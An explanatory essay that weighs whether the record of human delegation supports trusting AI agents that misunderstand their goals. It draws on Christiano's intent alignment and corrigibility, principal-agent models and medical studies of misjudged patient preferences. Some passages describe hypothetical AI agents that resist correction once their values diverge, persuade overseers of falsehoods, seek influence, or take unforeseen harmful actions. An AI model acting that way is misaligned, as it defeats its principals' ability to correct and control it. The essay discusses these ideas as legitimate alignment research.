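# What human delegation shows about trusting AI agents that misunderstand their goals

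## What is the argument from human delegation to AI agents?

Delegation means giving someone else a task and the authority to make some of the choices it involves. The one who delegates is the principal, and the one who does the work is the agent. Clients delegate to lawyers, homeowners to builders, and boards of directors to chief executives. People now also delegate to AI agents, which are software systems that carry out multi-step tasks, such as writing a program or ordering supplies, and make choices along the way.

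People who delegate rarely say everything they want. They leave out what seems obvious and what they have not yet thought about, so their agents have to guess. Agents sometimes guess wrong, yet people keep hiring them, mostly with tolerable results. A hopeful argument about AI builds on this record. If people can rely on human agents who partly misunderstand them, perhaps they can rely on AI agents that do the same. Whether the argument holds depends on why human delegation works and whether those reasons also apply to AI agents.

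### Misunderstanding, conflict of interest and lack of skill

Suppose the owner of a small firm tells her office manager to cut what the firm pays its suppliers. The manager invites new bids, takes the lowest, and ends the contracts of two local suppliers who have served the firm for decades. The owner wanted lower costs, but she also wanted to keep those two suppliers, and never said so because she assumed he knew. The manager misunderstood her, meaning here that he was trying to serve her but had a wrong belief about what she wanted.

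The same task can also fail because of a conflict of interest or a lack of skill. If the manager knew that the owner valued the local suppliers but dropped them because the winning bidder was his brother-in-law, he had a conflict of interest, since he preferred an outcome that she did not want. He lacked skill if he knew and shared her wishes but forgot to add freight charges when he compared the bids, and so signed a contract that costs more than the old one.

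In all three cases the owner ends up with a bad contract, but explaining what she wanted only helps if the manager misunderstood her. Once he hears about the local suppliers, he will change course and probably try to win them back. A manager who is helping his brother-in-law already knew what she wanted, so an explanation won't change what he does. The manager who forgot the freight charges needs training or a colleague to check his sums. Economists have built most of their principal-agent models around conflicts of interest. Real cases often have more than one cause. For example, a manager who dislikes dealing with the local suppliers may be a little too ready to believe that the owner doesn't care about them.

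"What the principal wants" can mean everything the principal wants or only what the principal wants the agent to do. *What term do people use for the definition of alignment*, a question posted on the AI Alignment Forum, gives the example of an employer who wants his parents to be well looked after but does not intend his employee to do it. An employee who does not look after the parents has not misunderstood him. The owner's wish to keep her two suppliers is different, because it limits how the manager should do the job she gave him.

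### Intent alignment

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made a similar distinction for AI systems in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018). He calls an AI system A aligned with its operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". Researchers now usually call this property intent alignment, to distinguish it from broader uses of "alignment". Christiano models such a system on a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to do what H wants. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk research, he described the AI systems he had in mind as doing all the things that people now do for one another.

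The definition concerns motives, not knowledge or ability. On Christiano's account, an aligned assistant may misread an instruction, fail to foresee a side effect, or foresee it without realising that H would mind. It may even build an unaligned AI system while trying to build an aligned one. Learning more about H would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned.

Christiano makes the point precise with a distinction from philosophy. Suppose that A believes H likes apples and goes out to buy some, but H prefers oranges. The sentence "A is trying to do what H wants" is false when read *de re*, as a statement about the particular thing A is trying to do, because A is trying to buy apples and H does not want apples. It is true when read *de dicto*, as a description of A's aim, because A is trying to do whatever H wants and is wrong about what that is. Christiano intends the *de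 dicto* reading. The office manager who drops the local suppliers is therefore intent-aligned, and so would be an AI purchasing agent that made the same mistake for the same reason.

Christiano keeps the definition this narrow because he thinks many of the problems it leaves out are much less urgent and will probably need quite different techniques. The claim about urgency is open to dispute, and human delegation is directly relevant to it. If principals can usually contain the harm done by well-meaning agents who misunderstand them, then giving an AI system the right motive solves most of the problem. Otherwise, an intent-aligned system might still do great damage.

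He also concedes that the definition is "extremely imprecise". It is unclear what "trying" means for a machine, and the objective that developers trained it on does not settle the question. He points out that evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness, yet it would be wrong to say that people have an incentive to maximise it. An owner has a lifetime's practice in judging whether a manager means well, but no such practice with AI systems. The argument from human delegation does not address this difficulty, because it assumes the agent is already trying to help.

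### Corrigibility as a broad basin

Intent alignment would be of little help if every misunderstanding were permanent. Christiano's earlier post *Corrigibility* (2017) explains why he thinks they need not last. He uses "corrigible" broadly, for an AI system that helps its principal find and correct mistakes in how the system was built, stay informed about what it is doing, clarify their own preferences, and remain in effective control. A related idea is correctability, the principal's ability to notice a misunderstanding, correct it and undo its effects with the agent's cooperation. Correctability also depends on the agent's surroundings, since even a perfectly corrigible manager cannot give the owner her suppliers back if they have since gone out of business.

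Christiano's central claim in *Corrigibility* is that a sufficiently corrigible agent tends to become more corrigible over time. He calls this a "broad basin of attraction". In mathematics, a basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which a system ends up in the same place, as a marble released anywhere inside a bowl rolls to the bottom. If he is right, developers do not have to make an agent perfectly corrigible at the start, only corrigible enough that it tends to become more so.

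An agent generally prefers to create other agents that share its own preferences, so one with a slightly distorted copy of its principal's preferences would tend to pass the distortion on. A corrigible agent instead prefers to create agents that share the *principal's* preferences. Even if it knows those preferences only roughly, it knows that the principal would want it to understand them better. In the firm, the first kind of manager trains his deputies to find the lowest price. The second kind tells them that the owner's wishes come first, that he thinks she wants the lowest price, and that they should speak up if they hear otherwise, so if he is wrong, there is a good chance that someone will notice.

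Christiano argues that an agent can start with very little knowledge, because it does not need an accurate model of human preferences to predict that people want a robot to turn off when they press its off button and do not want it to lie to them. He adds that these predictions should improve as systems become more capable.

The claim applies only if the agent accepts correction because the principal wants it to. Christiano contrasts this with an agent that cooperates only because it believes it shares the principal's long-term values. Once their values diverge even slightly, that agent has a reason to resist correction, and the relationship becomes adversarial. For example, a manager who follows the owner's orders only when he thinks they are good for the firm might secretly keep using the new supplier after she has told him to go back to the old ones.

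Christiano called this picture a simplification and "not at all formal". He granted that some small changes to a system could still push it out of the basin, and wrote that corrigibility learned through training does not protect against failures of the training itself. The post contains no experiments, so it is best read as a reason to expect that errors shrink under correction, which can be tested.

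It can also be unclear what keeping a person in control requires. Stuart Armstrong, in *The limits of corrigibility* (2018), imagined a valet helping an ageing billionaire write his will. The billionaire asks for the family albums, and the valet can influence his decision by choosing which photographs of the grandnephews to put on top. An honest valet would pick a representative selection. But suppose the billionaire wants to leave his money to a good charity and asks the valet to teach him what a good charity is. Almost any lesson will shape what he ends up wanting, and the instruction to keep him in control doesn't determine which lesson is right. Armstrong concluded that corrigibility in a strong, long-term sense requires the agent to work out human values first, although weaker forms could still be useful along the way.

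Christiano answered under Armstrong's post that the principal can ask the agent what it is trying to achieve. If the agent replies that it wants to change the principal's mind, the principal can object, and it will stop. Only an agent that lied or ignored the objection would escape correction, which would be a far more blatant failure. The writer Wei Dai replied that even an entirely honest agent might reason badly and persuade the principal of something false, removing the disagreement that would have led to a correction. Christiano accepted that the basin itself can move in this way, but treated this as a separate and less pressing problem.

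Dai's case has an ordinary counterpart in the firm. The manager shows the owner a careful spreadsheet that leaves out goodwill and deliveries made at short notice, and she comes to agree with him that the local suppliers are not worth keeping. She has now approved his misunderstanding. This seems a modest worry for a single purchasing decision, since late deliveries will soon remind her of what she used to value. It is more serious when an agent advises on questions where events would not soon reveal the mistake.

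### The argument in four premises

Christiano's posts supply the comparison with a human assistant and a mechanism by which errors might shrink. They do not examine how delegation between people turns out in practice. An argument that rests on that record needs four premises:

1. Human agents often misunderstand what their principals want.
2. Delegating to them is nevertheless tolerably safe.
3. It is safe because of identifiable supports, meaning practices and conditions that make it tolerable to rely on an agent who may misunderstand.
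4. Those supports also work for AI agents.

The conclusion is that people can delegate with acceptable risk to AI agents that mean well but sometimes misunderstand their goals, if the supports are in place. This conclusion does not extend to AI systems with aims of their own.

Three of these supports are knowledge both sides share without stating it, habits of stopping or asking when in doubt, and working conditions in which people admit they do not understand. The others are review by colleagues, audits of sampled work, authority that grows with an agent's record, and commitments the principal can cancel.

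To measure how often human agents misunderstand their clients' goals, researchers have to ask both sides separately. For instance, a client can rank several outcomes and the professional can guess the ranking. Such measurements exist for several professions. Frequent mismatches on things that matter to the client would confirm the premise that human agents often misunderstand. If mismatches were rare or trivial, the argument would lose its support, because a good record among agents who nearly always understand their clients wouldn't show that agents who often misunderstand can be trusted.

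Delegation is tolerably safe if principals do better by delegating than by doing the work themselves, even after counting the losses that misunderstandings cause. Records of disputes, accidents and abandoned projects could confirm or refute this, if investigators separated misunderstanding from bad faith and incompetence. But such records are biased in the argument's favour, because principals tend to keep for themselves the tasks in which a misunderstanding would ruin them. The records therefore come largely from tasks that were fairly safe to begin with. Some misunderstandings also never come to light.

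The argument depends mostly on the claim that the supports are what make delegation safe, which is harder to establish. The best evidence would come from comparing similar cases with and without a given support. If harm rises when reviewers stop reviewing, review was preventing some of it. If harm stays the same, the safety must have another source. One plausible source is that most delegated tasks have low stakes. Another is that people work slowly, so the owner may hear about the new bids before the manager has signed anything. A third is that people are alike, so a manager who has had a favourite shop of his own can guess how the owner feels about hers. Nobody designed these conditions as safeguards, and a principal who replaces a person with a machine could lose them without noticing.

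Each support needs to be tested separately on AI agents. Researchers can apply the same check to AI agents and to people on comparable tasks, then compare the share of errors found and the harm that remains. A support that works very well among people might fail with AI agents if it depends on an agent's fear for its reputation or on the hours a person needs to do the work. Other supports might work better with AI agents, since a developer can run an agent through the same task a thousand times, which no employer can do with a manager. The premise could therefore be true of only some supports, in which case the conclusion would apply only to the kinds of task those supports protect.

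### Recognising which decisions to raise

The main counter-claim is that correction fails in the cases where it is most needed, however willing the agent is to accept it. An owner who looked at every decision would not be delegating, so she relies on the manager to bring her the ones that matter. But he has to pick them out using the same understanding of her wishes that may be wrong. If he does not know that she cares about the two local suppliers, replacing them looks to him like routine purchasing. He is not hiding it from her, but he does not think to ask, and she finds out from the suppliers after they have been replaced.

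Christiano had already allowed for this sort of mistake in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*. He wrote that an aligned agent should decide whether to ask by weighing how important the decision is to H, how confident it is in its guess and how annoying the question would be, and that it may misjudge this and fail to ask when it should. He disagrees with the critics about how often this would happen and how bad it would be. In the exchange with Dai, he expected an AI system to be conservative about irreversible commitments, just as a person would be. The idea is that an agent can often tell that a decision is important without knowing what the right decision is. For example, a manager who knows nothing of the owner's feelings could still see from the dates on the contracts that a relationship has lasted several decades, and anyone would consider ending it a large step.

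This reply covers many cases but probably not all, because whether a step is reversible depends partly on what the principal cares about. The manager may see a twelve-month contract that the firm can exit at little cost, while the owner sees two families who will not forget how she treated them. An agent that judges importance by outward signs will catch decisions that involve a lot of money or are formally hard to undo, but it will miss those that matter for reasons it doesn't know about.

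Dai was more pessimistic about teaching an AI system to judge such things at all. In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), he argued that a system that learns from people in large portions risks corrupting its teachers and then learning from them in that state, while one that learns in small portions will not get all the information it needs. He saw no clear way to do it safely, though he later wrote that he had misunderstood what Christiano meant by corrigibility. He was discussing a particular training proposal, so the dilemma does not necessarily apply to systems trained by other methods.

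An investigator could measure how serious this objection is by asking a principal to mark the decisions she would have wanted to hear about, then comparing her list with the decisions the agent raised. Suppose a manager makes 1,000 decisions in a year, the owner would want to hear about 20 of them, and he recognises 90 percent of those. He raises 18 and misses two. If he also raises 5 percent of the other 980, she answers 49 unnecessary questions. He could avoid both misses by asking about everything, but then she would be making all his decisions. The investigator would also need to record how serious each miss was, since one of the two may be the decision to drop the local suppliers.

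## What does economic theory say about an agent who means well but misreads the goal?

Economists most often study delegation with a model of hidden effort. Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), sets out the standard version. The agent chooses an effort e, and the result is x = e + ε, where ε stands for luck. Effort has a cost to him, c(e), because he would rather be doing something else. The principal sees the result but not the effort. On a fixed wage the agent would do as little as he could get away with, so she makes his pay depend on x to give him a reason to do more.

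The bonus has a price, because luck now moves his income and he dislikes risk. If she pays him a fixed sum plus a share α of the result, the best share is

α = 1 / (1 + rσ²c″)

where r is his dislike of risk, σ² is the variance of luck, and c″ is how quickly each further unit of effort becomes more costly. The more luck matters, the smaller the share should be.

Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, give the example of a mine that yields either $2,000 or $500 of gold. The chance of the better result is two in three if the miner works hard and one in three if he does not. With no bonus he shirks, and the mine's owner expects a profit of $1,000. A $100 bonus for the better result gets him to work hard and raises her expected profit to about $1,433.

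Now suppose the miner was already working hard because he wants her to do well. Without the bonus she would expect $1,500, so paying it costs her about $67 on average and gains her nothing. Suppose also that he is leaving the richest tunnel alone because he wrongly thinks she wants it preserved. The bonus will not lead him to mine it, because he believes that would go against her wishes. The hidden-effort model cannot represent his mistake, because Holmström assumes that principal and agent know each other's utility functions and hold the same beliefs about how actions lead to results.

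A bonus does give an agent some information about what the principal wants. If the office manager's contract paid him extra for keeping the two local suppliers, he would understand that they mattered. But the owner could have told him so without paying a bonus, and either way she would first have to think of mentioning the suppliers.

A bonus can also mislead an agent about the goal. Holmström describes a principal who values one activity, e₁, but can measure only the sum e₁ + e₂. The agent can therefore raise the measured total through e₂, which is worthless to her. The American bank Wells Fargo pushed its branch managers to sell more products to each customer, and some of them opened accounts without the customers' knowledge. They presumably knew that the bank had no use for empty accounts, so this was a conflict of interest. An honest agent can go wrong in a similar way. If the owner pays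 her manager a share of what he saves on supplies, he may reasonably conclude that she cares most about savings.

### Shared aims and different information

Garicano and Rayo (2015), in *Why organizations fail*, write that people fail to act together either because they "do not want to" or because they "do not know how to". The second reason includes being unable to make themselves precisely understood. Their survey has four sections on incentives and one on these limits of knowledge and reasoning. Garicano and Prat (2011), in *Organizational Economics with Cognitive Costs*, also found that economists had studied motives more than coordination among people who share a goal.

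The main theory of people who share a goal is team theory, which Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed from the 1950s. *Economic Analysis of Teams* (2006) quotes their definition of a team as "an organization the members of which have only common interests". Each member i chooses an action aᵢ based on a signal yᵢ, which depends on the state of the world x. All want to maximise the expected value of the same payoff, ω(x, a₁, …, aₙ). They can still do badly, because none of them sees everything the others see.

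We can apply this to misunderstanding by treating the owner's wishes as part of the state of the world. She knows them exactly, while the manager has only a rough signal of them, such as her instruction to cut costs. As Garicano and Prat explain, giving a team member more accurate information can never lower the team's expected payoff, because he could always ignore it and act as before. This need not be true when interests conflict, since one side may use what it learns against the other. The only downside of telling a well-meaning agent more about the goal is therefore the time and effort it takes. Garicano and Prat consider team theory's failure to quantify that downside its main weakness.

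Team theory also leaves out the more dangerous kind of misunderstanding, in which the agent is certain of the wrong goal. In an encyclopedia entry, Radner (2018) writes that team members have common beliefs as well as common interests, though their information may differ. They therefore agree on how reliable each signal is. A manager in such a team knows that "cut costs" is a vague instruction and allows for it, perhaps by leaving long-standing suppliers alone until he has heard more. He will sometimes guess wrong, but not consistently in one direction, because he would have corrected for any bias he knew about. The theory does not cover a manager who is wrongly certain that the owner cares only about price.

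### Limits on discretion

Another way to deal with an agent who may choose badly is to control his choices. In Herbert Simon's 1951 model of employment, a worker accepts an employer's authority when he lets her select his actions, as long as they fall within his "area of acceptance" (quoted in Aghion and Tirole, 1997, *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*). The employer does not have to say in advance exactly what she wants, which helps if she does not know yet. She can also correct a misunderstanding by giving a new order, without renegotiating the contract.

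In the delegation problem Holmström studied in 1977, the agent knows more than the principal but prefers somewhat different actions, and the principal decides which actions he may choose from. How far she should restrict him depends on how wrong his choices are likely to be compared with her own. A simple model shows this trade-off, and it applies whether the agent misreads the goal or disagrees with it.

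Suppose the office manager orders parts, and the firm needs to hold between one and two months' stock. If we count only the months beyond the first, the right order lies between 0 and 1. The right order depends on customers' plans, which only the manager sees, and the owner considers every value in that range equally likely. The loss is the square of the difference between the actual order and the right one, so doubling the error quadruples the loss.

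If the owner decides alone, she should choose ½, and her average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083, the variance of a uniform distribution on 0 to 1. Suppose instead that the manager decides. He thinks she is more afraid of running out than she really is, so he orders too much by b on average, with a random error of variance s² around that. The average loss is then b² + s², and she should delegate whenever

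b² + s² < 1/12

With no random error, b can be as large as 0.288. The manager can be wrong by more than a quarter of the whole range and the owner still does better by leaving the order to him, because only he knows what customers are planning. If b is 0.25 and s is 0.15, the sum is 0.085, and she should decide herself.

She may be able to do better still by setting a ceiling. Suppose there is no random error and b = 0.2, so he always orders 0.2 too much. She forbids any order above 1 − b, which is 0.8. When the right order is below 0.6, the ceiling makes no difference and the loss is b², or 0.04. When the right order is between 0.6 and 1, he orders 0.8, which is at most 0.2 away and usually closer. The average loss works out as

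b²(1 − 2b) + 2b³/3 = b² − 4b³/3

which is 0.029 instead of 0.040. No other ceiling does better, because 0.8 is the average of the right orders in the cases where the ceiling binds.

To choose a ceiling over a floor, though, she has to know that he errs upward. If he orders 0.2 too little, he never goes above 0.8, so a ceiling there has no effect and she needs a floor. She could guard against both errors with a floor at 0.2 and a ceiling at 0.8, but only if she has a good idea of how large his error is. If he understands her perfectly, the ceiling makes him order too little whenever the right order is above 0.8, which raises the loss from zero to about 0.003.

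A principal can often predict the direction of a conflict of interest. For example, a manager who takes the blame for shortages will want too much stock. Misunderstandings are harder to predict. If the owner knew that the manager was overestimating how much stock she wanted, she could tell him, and that would eliminate her loss, which no ceiling on stock could do.

Limits are more useful against misunderstandings she cannot foresee, provided she can tell which orders could never be right. Suppose the manager gets 99 orders in 100 exactly right, but misreads her in the hundredth and orders three months' too much stock. His average loss is 9/100, or 0.09, so she would do better to decide every order herself. A rule against holding more than two months' stock brings the average loss below 0.01, and she can set it without knowing why he might go wrong.

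### Reports and vetoes

The owner can also ask the manager for a report and decide herself. How well that works depends on whether he misunderstands her or disagrees with her. The table gives her average loss in each case when he would order 0.2 too much, with no random error.

| Arrangement | Conflict of interest: he wants 0.2 more than she does | Misunderstanding: he thinks she wants 0.2 more than she does |
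|---|---|---|
| She decides alone | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| He decides freely | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| He decides under a ceiling of 0.8 | 0.029 | 0.029 |
| She explains what she wants, then he decides | 0.040 | 0 |
| He reports what customers plan, then she decides | 0.061 | 0 |

The loss of 0.061 arises because a manager who wants more stock would exaggerate customers' plans if she believed his exact figures. The most detailed report she can trust is only whether the right order is above or below 0.1, so she orders the midpoint of the reported range, 0.55 or 0.05. When the right order is exactly 0.1, he would like 0.3, halfway between the two orders, so he has nothing to gain by lying.

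Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found more generally that a principal should delegate to a better-informed agent instead of asking for reports, as long as the conflict between them is not too large compared with her uncertainty. He also found that keeping a veto typically makes her worse off unless the conflict is extreme.

These conclusions do not apply to a manager who only misunderstands the goal. He has no reason to exaggerate or to shape his proposals to get them past her veto, so she loses only time by asking him. But his report has to include the facts, because if he just recommends an order of 0.7, she cannot tell that the figure is 0.2 too high.

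Holmström learned something similar before he became an economist, when he built small mathematical models of factories for a Finnish conglomerate. To find out what a model was missing, he showed the staff the plan it produced and then took what he calls the key step, which was explaining why the model had produced that plan.

A right to overrule the agent is worth little if the principal seldom knows enough to use it. Aghion and Tirole therefore distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In their model, the principal finds out which project is best for her with probability p, and the agent finds out which one he prefers with probability q. If only one of them is informed, the other goes along with that choice. The principal's best project is worth B to her, and the agent's choice is worth αB on average. Leaving aside the cost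 of finding out, formal authority is worth

pq(1 − α)B

to her. With p = 0.2, q = 0.8, α = 0.7 and B = 100, that comes to 4.8. If she is so overloaded that p falls to 0.05, it comes to 1.2, and she approves nearly everything he proposes.

Aghion and Tirole attribute the gap between α and 1 to the agent's private interests, but the calculation is the same if the agent misreads the principal's wishes instead. However, an agent with private interests puts less work into finding projects if the principal may overrule him, while a well-meaning agent loses nothing he wanted when a better-informed principal does so. She therefore has little reason to give up the right to overrule a well-meaning agent, even if she will rarely use it. Aghion and Tirole also consider an arrangement in which the agent acts without approval and the principal can reverse his decisions at some loss to herself, so she does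 this only when enough is at stake.

### The dispute over AI agents

These models became part of an argument about AI after Christiano described a future in which AI systems pursue easily measured goals that diverge from what people want, and some seek influence for themselves. Robin Hanson (2019), in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, replied that he knew of nothing in the large literature on agency that gave reason to expect such a catastrophe. He distinguished agency rents, the extra income agents earn because others cannot see everything they know and do, from agency failure, in which the principal gets less of what she wants. He thought it plausible that both grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work, so a principal who gets twice as much done loses about twice as much but still gains overall.

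Hanson noted that economists usually model agents as perfectly rational, and typically find only modest rents and failures. He asked readers to imagine a twelve-year-old king or queen choosing people to manage the kingdom, and doubted that the child would do worse by choosing more capable people. He argued that anyone who thinks AI agents are radically different has to explain why.

His appeal to perfectly rational agents concerns only conflict of interest. In the standard model the agent already knows the principal's utility function, so economists cannot use it to learn whether cleverer agents misunderstand more or less. His claim about proportions can extend to misunderstanding only if the manager's errors grow no faster than the range of possible orders. If both double, every loss in the stock model quadruples, and the comparison between delegating and deciding alone does not change.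 If the errors grow faster, delegating eventually becomes the worse choice.

If a regent misunderstands what the young monarch wants, the monarch could gain or lose from the regent being more capable. A more capable regent may be better at working out what the child wants, as Christiano expects of more capable AI systems. But if he is wrongly convinced that the child wants a war, his greater ability also lets him wage a larger war.

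Stuart Armstrong (2019) answered Hanson with examples of real child monarchs in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...*. Edward V of England lost his throne, and probably his life, to his protector, Richard III. Athitayawong, the ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya in what is now Thailand, reigned for 36 days before his main administrator deposed him. Armstrong argued that economists study agents in settings where strong institutions punish gross betrayal, and that Hanson's conclusion holds only if institutions or rivals can restrain AI agents too. Readers commenting on the post objected that he had selected his cases and needed to show whether child rulers are deposed more often than adult ones.

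Armstrong's objection is about conflict of interest, since Richard III deposed Edward for his own gain, not because he misread Edward's wishes. The threat of punishment would do little to correct a loyal regent who misunderstands what the child wants, because he already believes he is doing it. Institutions could still help by telling him he is wrong or overturning his decisions.

Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson reviewed the literature in 2020 and concluded that existing models provide little evidence for or against the AI scenarios they considered. They searched extensively and asked contract theorists, but found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. They also called the models brittle, meaning their results can depend heavily on the exact assumptions. Both points apply to misunderstanding as well as to conflict of interest. In the stock model, for instance,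 one manager makes a huge error one time in a hundred. His orders are too large by only 0.03 on average, yet he does more harm than a manager who always orders 0.2 too much.

Carlier and Davidson's remarks on unforeseen actions bear most directly on misunderstanding. Most of the models assume that the principal knows everything the agent could do. The owner in the stock model can set a useful limit because she knows which orders could never be right. Carlier and Davidson cited an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which someone asks a machine to counter ocean acidification, and it does so with a chemical reaction that uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. A principal who had never imagined such a reaction could not have forbidden it, whether the machine misunderstood her or disregarded what she wanted.

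They doubted that economists would learn much by adding unforeseen actions to their models, because the results would follow almost directly from the assumptions. Hanson replied that ordinary delegation is full of things people are unaware of, and that if existing models were missing a large part of real agency problems, economists would have plenty of room to fill the gap. He added that simple models such as supply and demand are useful even though their conclusions follow quite directly. His reply is somewhat persuasive for the tasks people delegate now. But the shortage of models may also reflect economists' long preference for studying incentives, which Garicano and Prat describe.

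Some recent work on AI has the same emphasis. Rauba and colleagues apply principal-agent theory to systems in which one AI agent assigns tasks to others. They write that differences in information are not a problem in themselves when agents report truthfully and their incentives are fully aligned. The stock model is a counterexample, because the owner loses 0.040 per order when an honest manager who wants only to help acts on a wrong idea of what she wants. If he truthfully reported that he ordered what he thought she wanted, the report would not reveal the mistake.

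## How often do professionals misjudge what their clients want?

The argument's first premise is that human agents often misunderstand what their principals want. Much of the evidence comes from medicine, because many illnesses have several reasonable treatments and the best one depends on what the patient cares about. For example, many women with early breast cancer can choose between a mastectomy, which removes the whole breast, and a lumpectomy, which removes the tumour and some tissue around it. Women live equally long after either operation, but the cancer returns more often after a lumpectomy. A surgeon can't sensibly recommend one without knowing how the patient weighs keeping her breast against that risk.

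### Doctors and breast cancer patients

*Stop the silent misdiagnosis* (Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn, 2012) reports that doctors believed 71 percent of breast cancer patients rated keeping the breast as a top priority, when only 7 percent did. Doctors also believed that 96 percent of patients considering chemotherapy gave top priority to living as long as possible, when 59 percent did.

Both comparisons come from *Development of instruments to measure the quality of breast cancer treatment decisions* (2010), in which Clara Lee and colleagues were choosing items for a questionnaire, not testing how well doctors read their patients. On average, 17 patients and 21 providers answered each survey. *Decision Making About Breast Cancer Treatment* (Lee, Levin and Sepucha, 2008) apparently describes the same surveys. It reports 14 providers and 15 patients for surgery, and 27 providers and 17 patients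 for drug treatment after surgery. The well-known 7 percent is probably one patient, because these group sizes reproduce all four percentages: 10 of 14 is 71 percent, 1 of 15 is 7 percent, 26 of 27 is 96 percent and 10 of 17 is 59 percent.

The gap on keeping the breast is too wide to be chance alone, if the respondents were typical. The 95 percent confidence intervals don't overlap, running up to about 32 percent for patients (1 of 15) and from about 42 to 92 percent for providers (10 of 14). The wording of the question is a bigger problem. Respondents chose the three items they thought most important to patients' decisions, so the 71 percent seems to be the share of providers who chose keeping the breast, not their estimate of how many patients would. A provider who thought that 40 percent of patients cared greatly about it could reasonably have chosen it too.

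Another result supports this reading. Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn (2012) write in *Patients' Preferences Matter*, the longer report behind their article, that not one doctor thought avoiding a prosthesis was important to patients considering breast reconstruction. But Lee and colleagues found that 28 percent of providers rated it very or extremely important. The two results are consistent if the first counts only providers who put it in their top three.

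The patients were also survivors looking back, and a woman who has had a mastectomy may well say that keeping her breast had not mattered much. Providers did not have to guess how particular patients would answer. The surveys are reasonable evidence that doctors and patients, as groups, rank goals differently, but they don't measure how often doctors misjudge what an individual patient wants.

Lee, Belkora and colleagues (2011) found much better results in a larger survey, *The Quality of Decisions About Breast Cancer Surgery*. They questioned 266 women one to three months after their operations and concluded that 90.9 percent had received the surgery that matched their goals. The figure was 93.7 percent for women whose goals favored a lumpectomy and 82.8 percent for those whose goals favored a mastectomy.

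Their method probably overstates how well the surgeons matched treatments to the women's goals, though. The researchers fitted a statistical model to the women's goals, medical details and treatments, and counted an operation as a match if the model predicted it. If the surgeons had completely ignored one of the goals, it would have had no connection to treatment and the model would have given it no weight. Women who cared about that goal could then still count as well matched.

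The results for chemotherapy are less reassuring. *Measuring decision quality* (Lee et al., 2014), based on replies from 352 patients and 89 providers, found no association between patients' goals and the treatment they received. Most patients said nobody had asked what they preferred. Slides published by the National Academies summarize this research as patients getting the right treatment "most of the time", but list 18 percent who preferred a mastectomy and had a lumpectomy, and 16 percent who preferred chemotherapy and did not have it.

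In a study of breast reconstruction reported by UT Austin (2017), only 43 percent of patients both understood at least half of the important facts and made a choice consistent with their preferences. Some of the other 57 percent may have got what they wanted without knowing the facts, so they can't all be counted as cases of misjudgement.

### What patients choose once they are informed

Mulley and his co-authors also cite studies of decision aids, which are leaflets, videos or interactive programs that explain treatment options and their likely results. If patients choose differently after using an aid, some patients without one probably get treatment they would not have wanted had they known more.

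| Condition | Choosing surgery with usual care | Choosing surgery when better informed |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal menstrual bleeding | 48% | 38% |
| Stable angina (chest pain from narrowed heart arteries) | 75% | 58% |
| Back pain from a herniated disc | 47% | 32% |
| Back pain from spinal stenosis (a narrowed spinal canal) | 29% | 39% |

The figures for bleeding and angina come from randomised trials. In the bleeding trial, the women also had an interview to clarify what they wanted, so we can't credit the whole fall to information. The two back-pain groups moved in opposite directions, as you would expect, because herniated discs usually improve without surgery and spinal stenosis usually does not.

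These differences are minimum estimates of how many people would choose differently. A fall from 48 to 38 percent means that at least 10 women in 100 would have changed their choice, but if 5 moved towards surgery and 15 moved away from it, 20 would have changed. Mulley and colleagues also cite a review of 11 trials of major elective surgery in which demand fell by 20 percent. The results for benign prostate disease are less settled. In an observational study, 40 percent fewer men preferred surgery once they knew about its sexual side effects, while a small British trial found a shift towards surgery that could have been due to chance.

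Two of the authors had a stake in decision aids. Mulley received royalties and consulting fees for them, and Elwyn had founded a group that produces them. Their stake is a reason to rely more on the trial results than on the paper's account of how widespread the problem is.

The trials also measure something slightly different from a doctor's misunderstanding. Mulley and his co-authors define a preference diagnosis as the doctor's inference of what a patient would choose if fully informed. In one American study they cite, 88 percent of patients with stable heart disease wrongly believed that a procedure to open their arteries would reduce their risk of a heart attack. A doctor who agrees to such a patient's request has understood it, but he has misjudged what she wants if her goal is to avoid a heart attack. A manager is in the same position when the owner tells him to switch suppliers because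 she wrongly thinks the new supplier's price includes delivery.

### Relatives and AI predictors

When a patient can't speak for herself, a relative often has to decide for her. The usual ethical standard is substituted judgment, which means choosing what the patient would have chosen. Researchers can test how well relatives do this more directly than they have tested doctors. They ask a patient what treatment she would want in an imagined situation, then ask her relative to predict the answer.

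Shalowitz and colleagues pooled tests of this kind in a 2006 meta-analysis. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) reports that surrogates are rarely more than 68 percent accurate, even when they are close relatives. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* cites a systematic review in which surrogates were wrong about one time in three. Surrogates have often known the patient for decades, and most are presumably trying to answer correctly.

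*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* goes further and calls surrogates no more reliable than chance. With two options, 68 percent accuracy is clearly better than a coin toss, but it may not be better than assuming each patient wants what most people want. If 70 patients in 100 want resuscitation, a stranger who always predicts "yes" will be right 70 times.

In 2014, the ethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a related idea, called a patient preference predictor. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains that they wanted to survey many people about their characteristics, values and treatment wishes, then use a statistical model to estimate what a similar patient would choose.

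*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) reports a first test of using machine learning to predict whether a person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. The test used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland. One model used only demographic data, another added information likely to be in medical records, and a third included more about the person's own preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, and the best was 70.6 percent accurate. But the models predicted survey answers, and people who know little about the chances of surviving resuscitation may give answers they would later change.

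Language models have reached similar accuracy. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues tested GPT-4, an OpenAI model first released in 2023, on 50 synthetic patients built from the answers of real people with a history of cancer. Each question offered two treatments that differed in survival, health limitations and cost. After seeing 28 of a patient's choices, GPT-4 predicted another 20 with 70.5 percent accuracy. In a separate experiment, its accuracy was 53 percent after five choices and 64 percent after ten, then levelled off. It was more accurate when the treatments differed more obviously. Newer models might do better, but few patients leave a record of even ten such choices.

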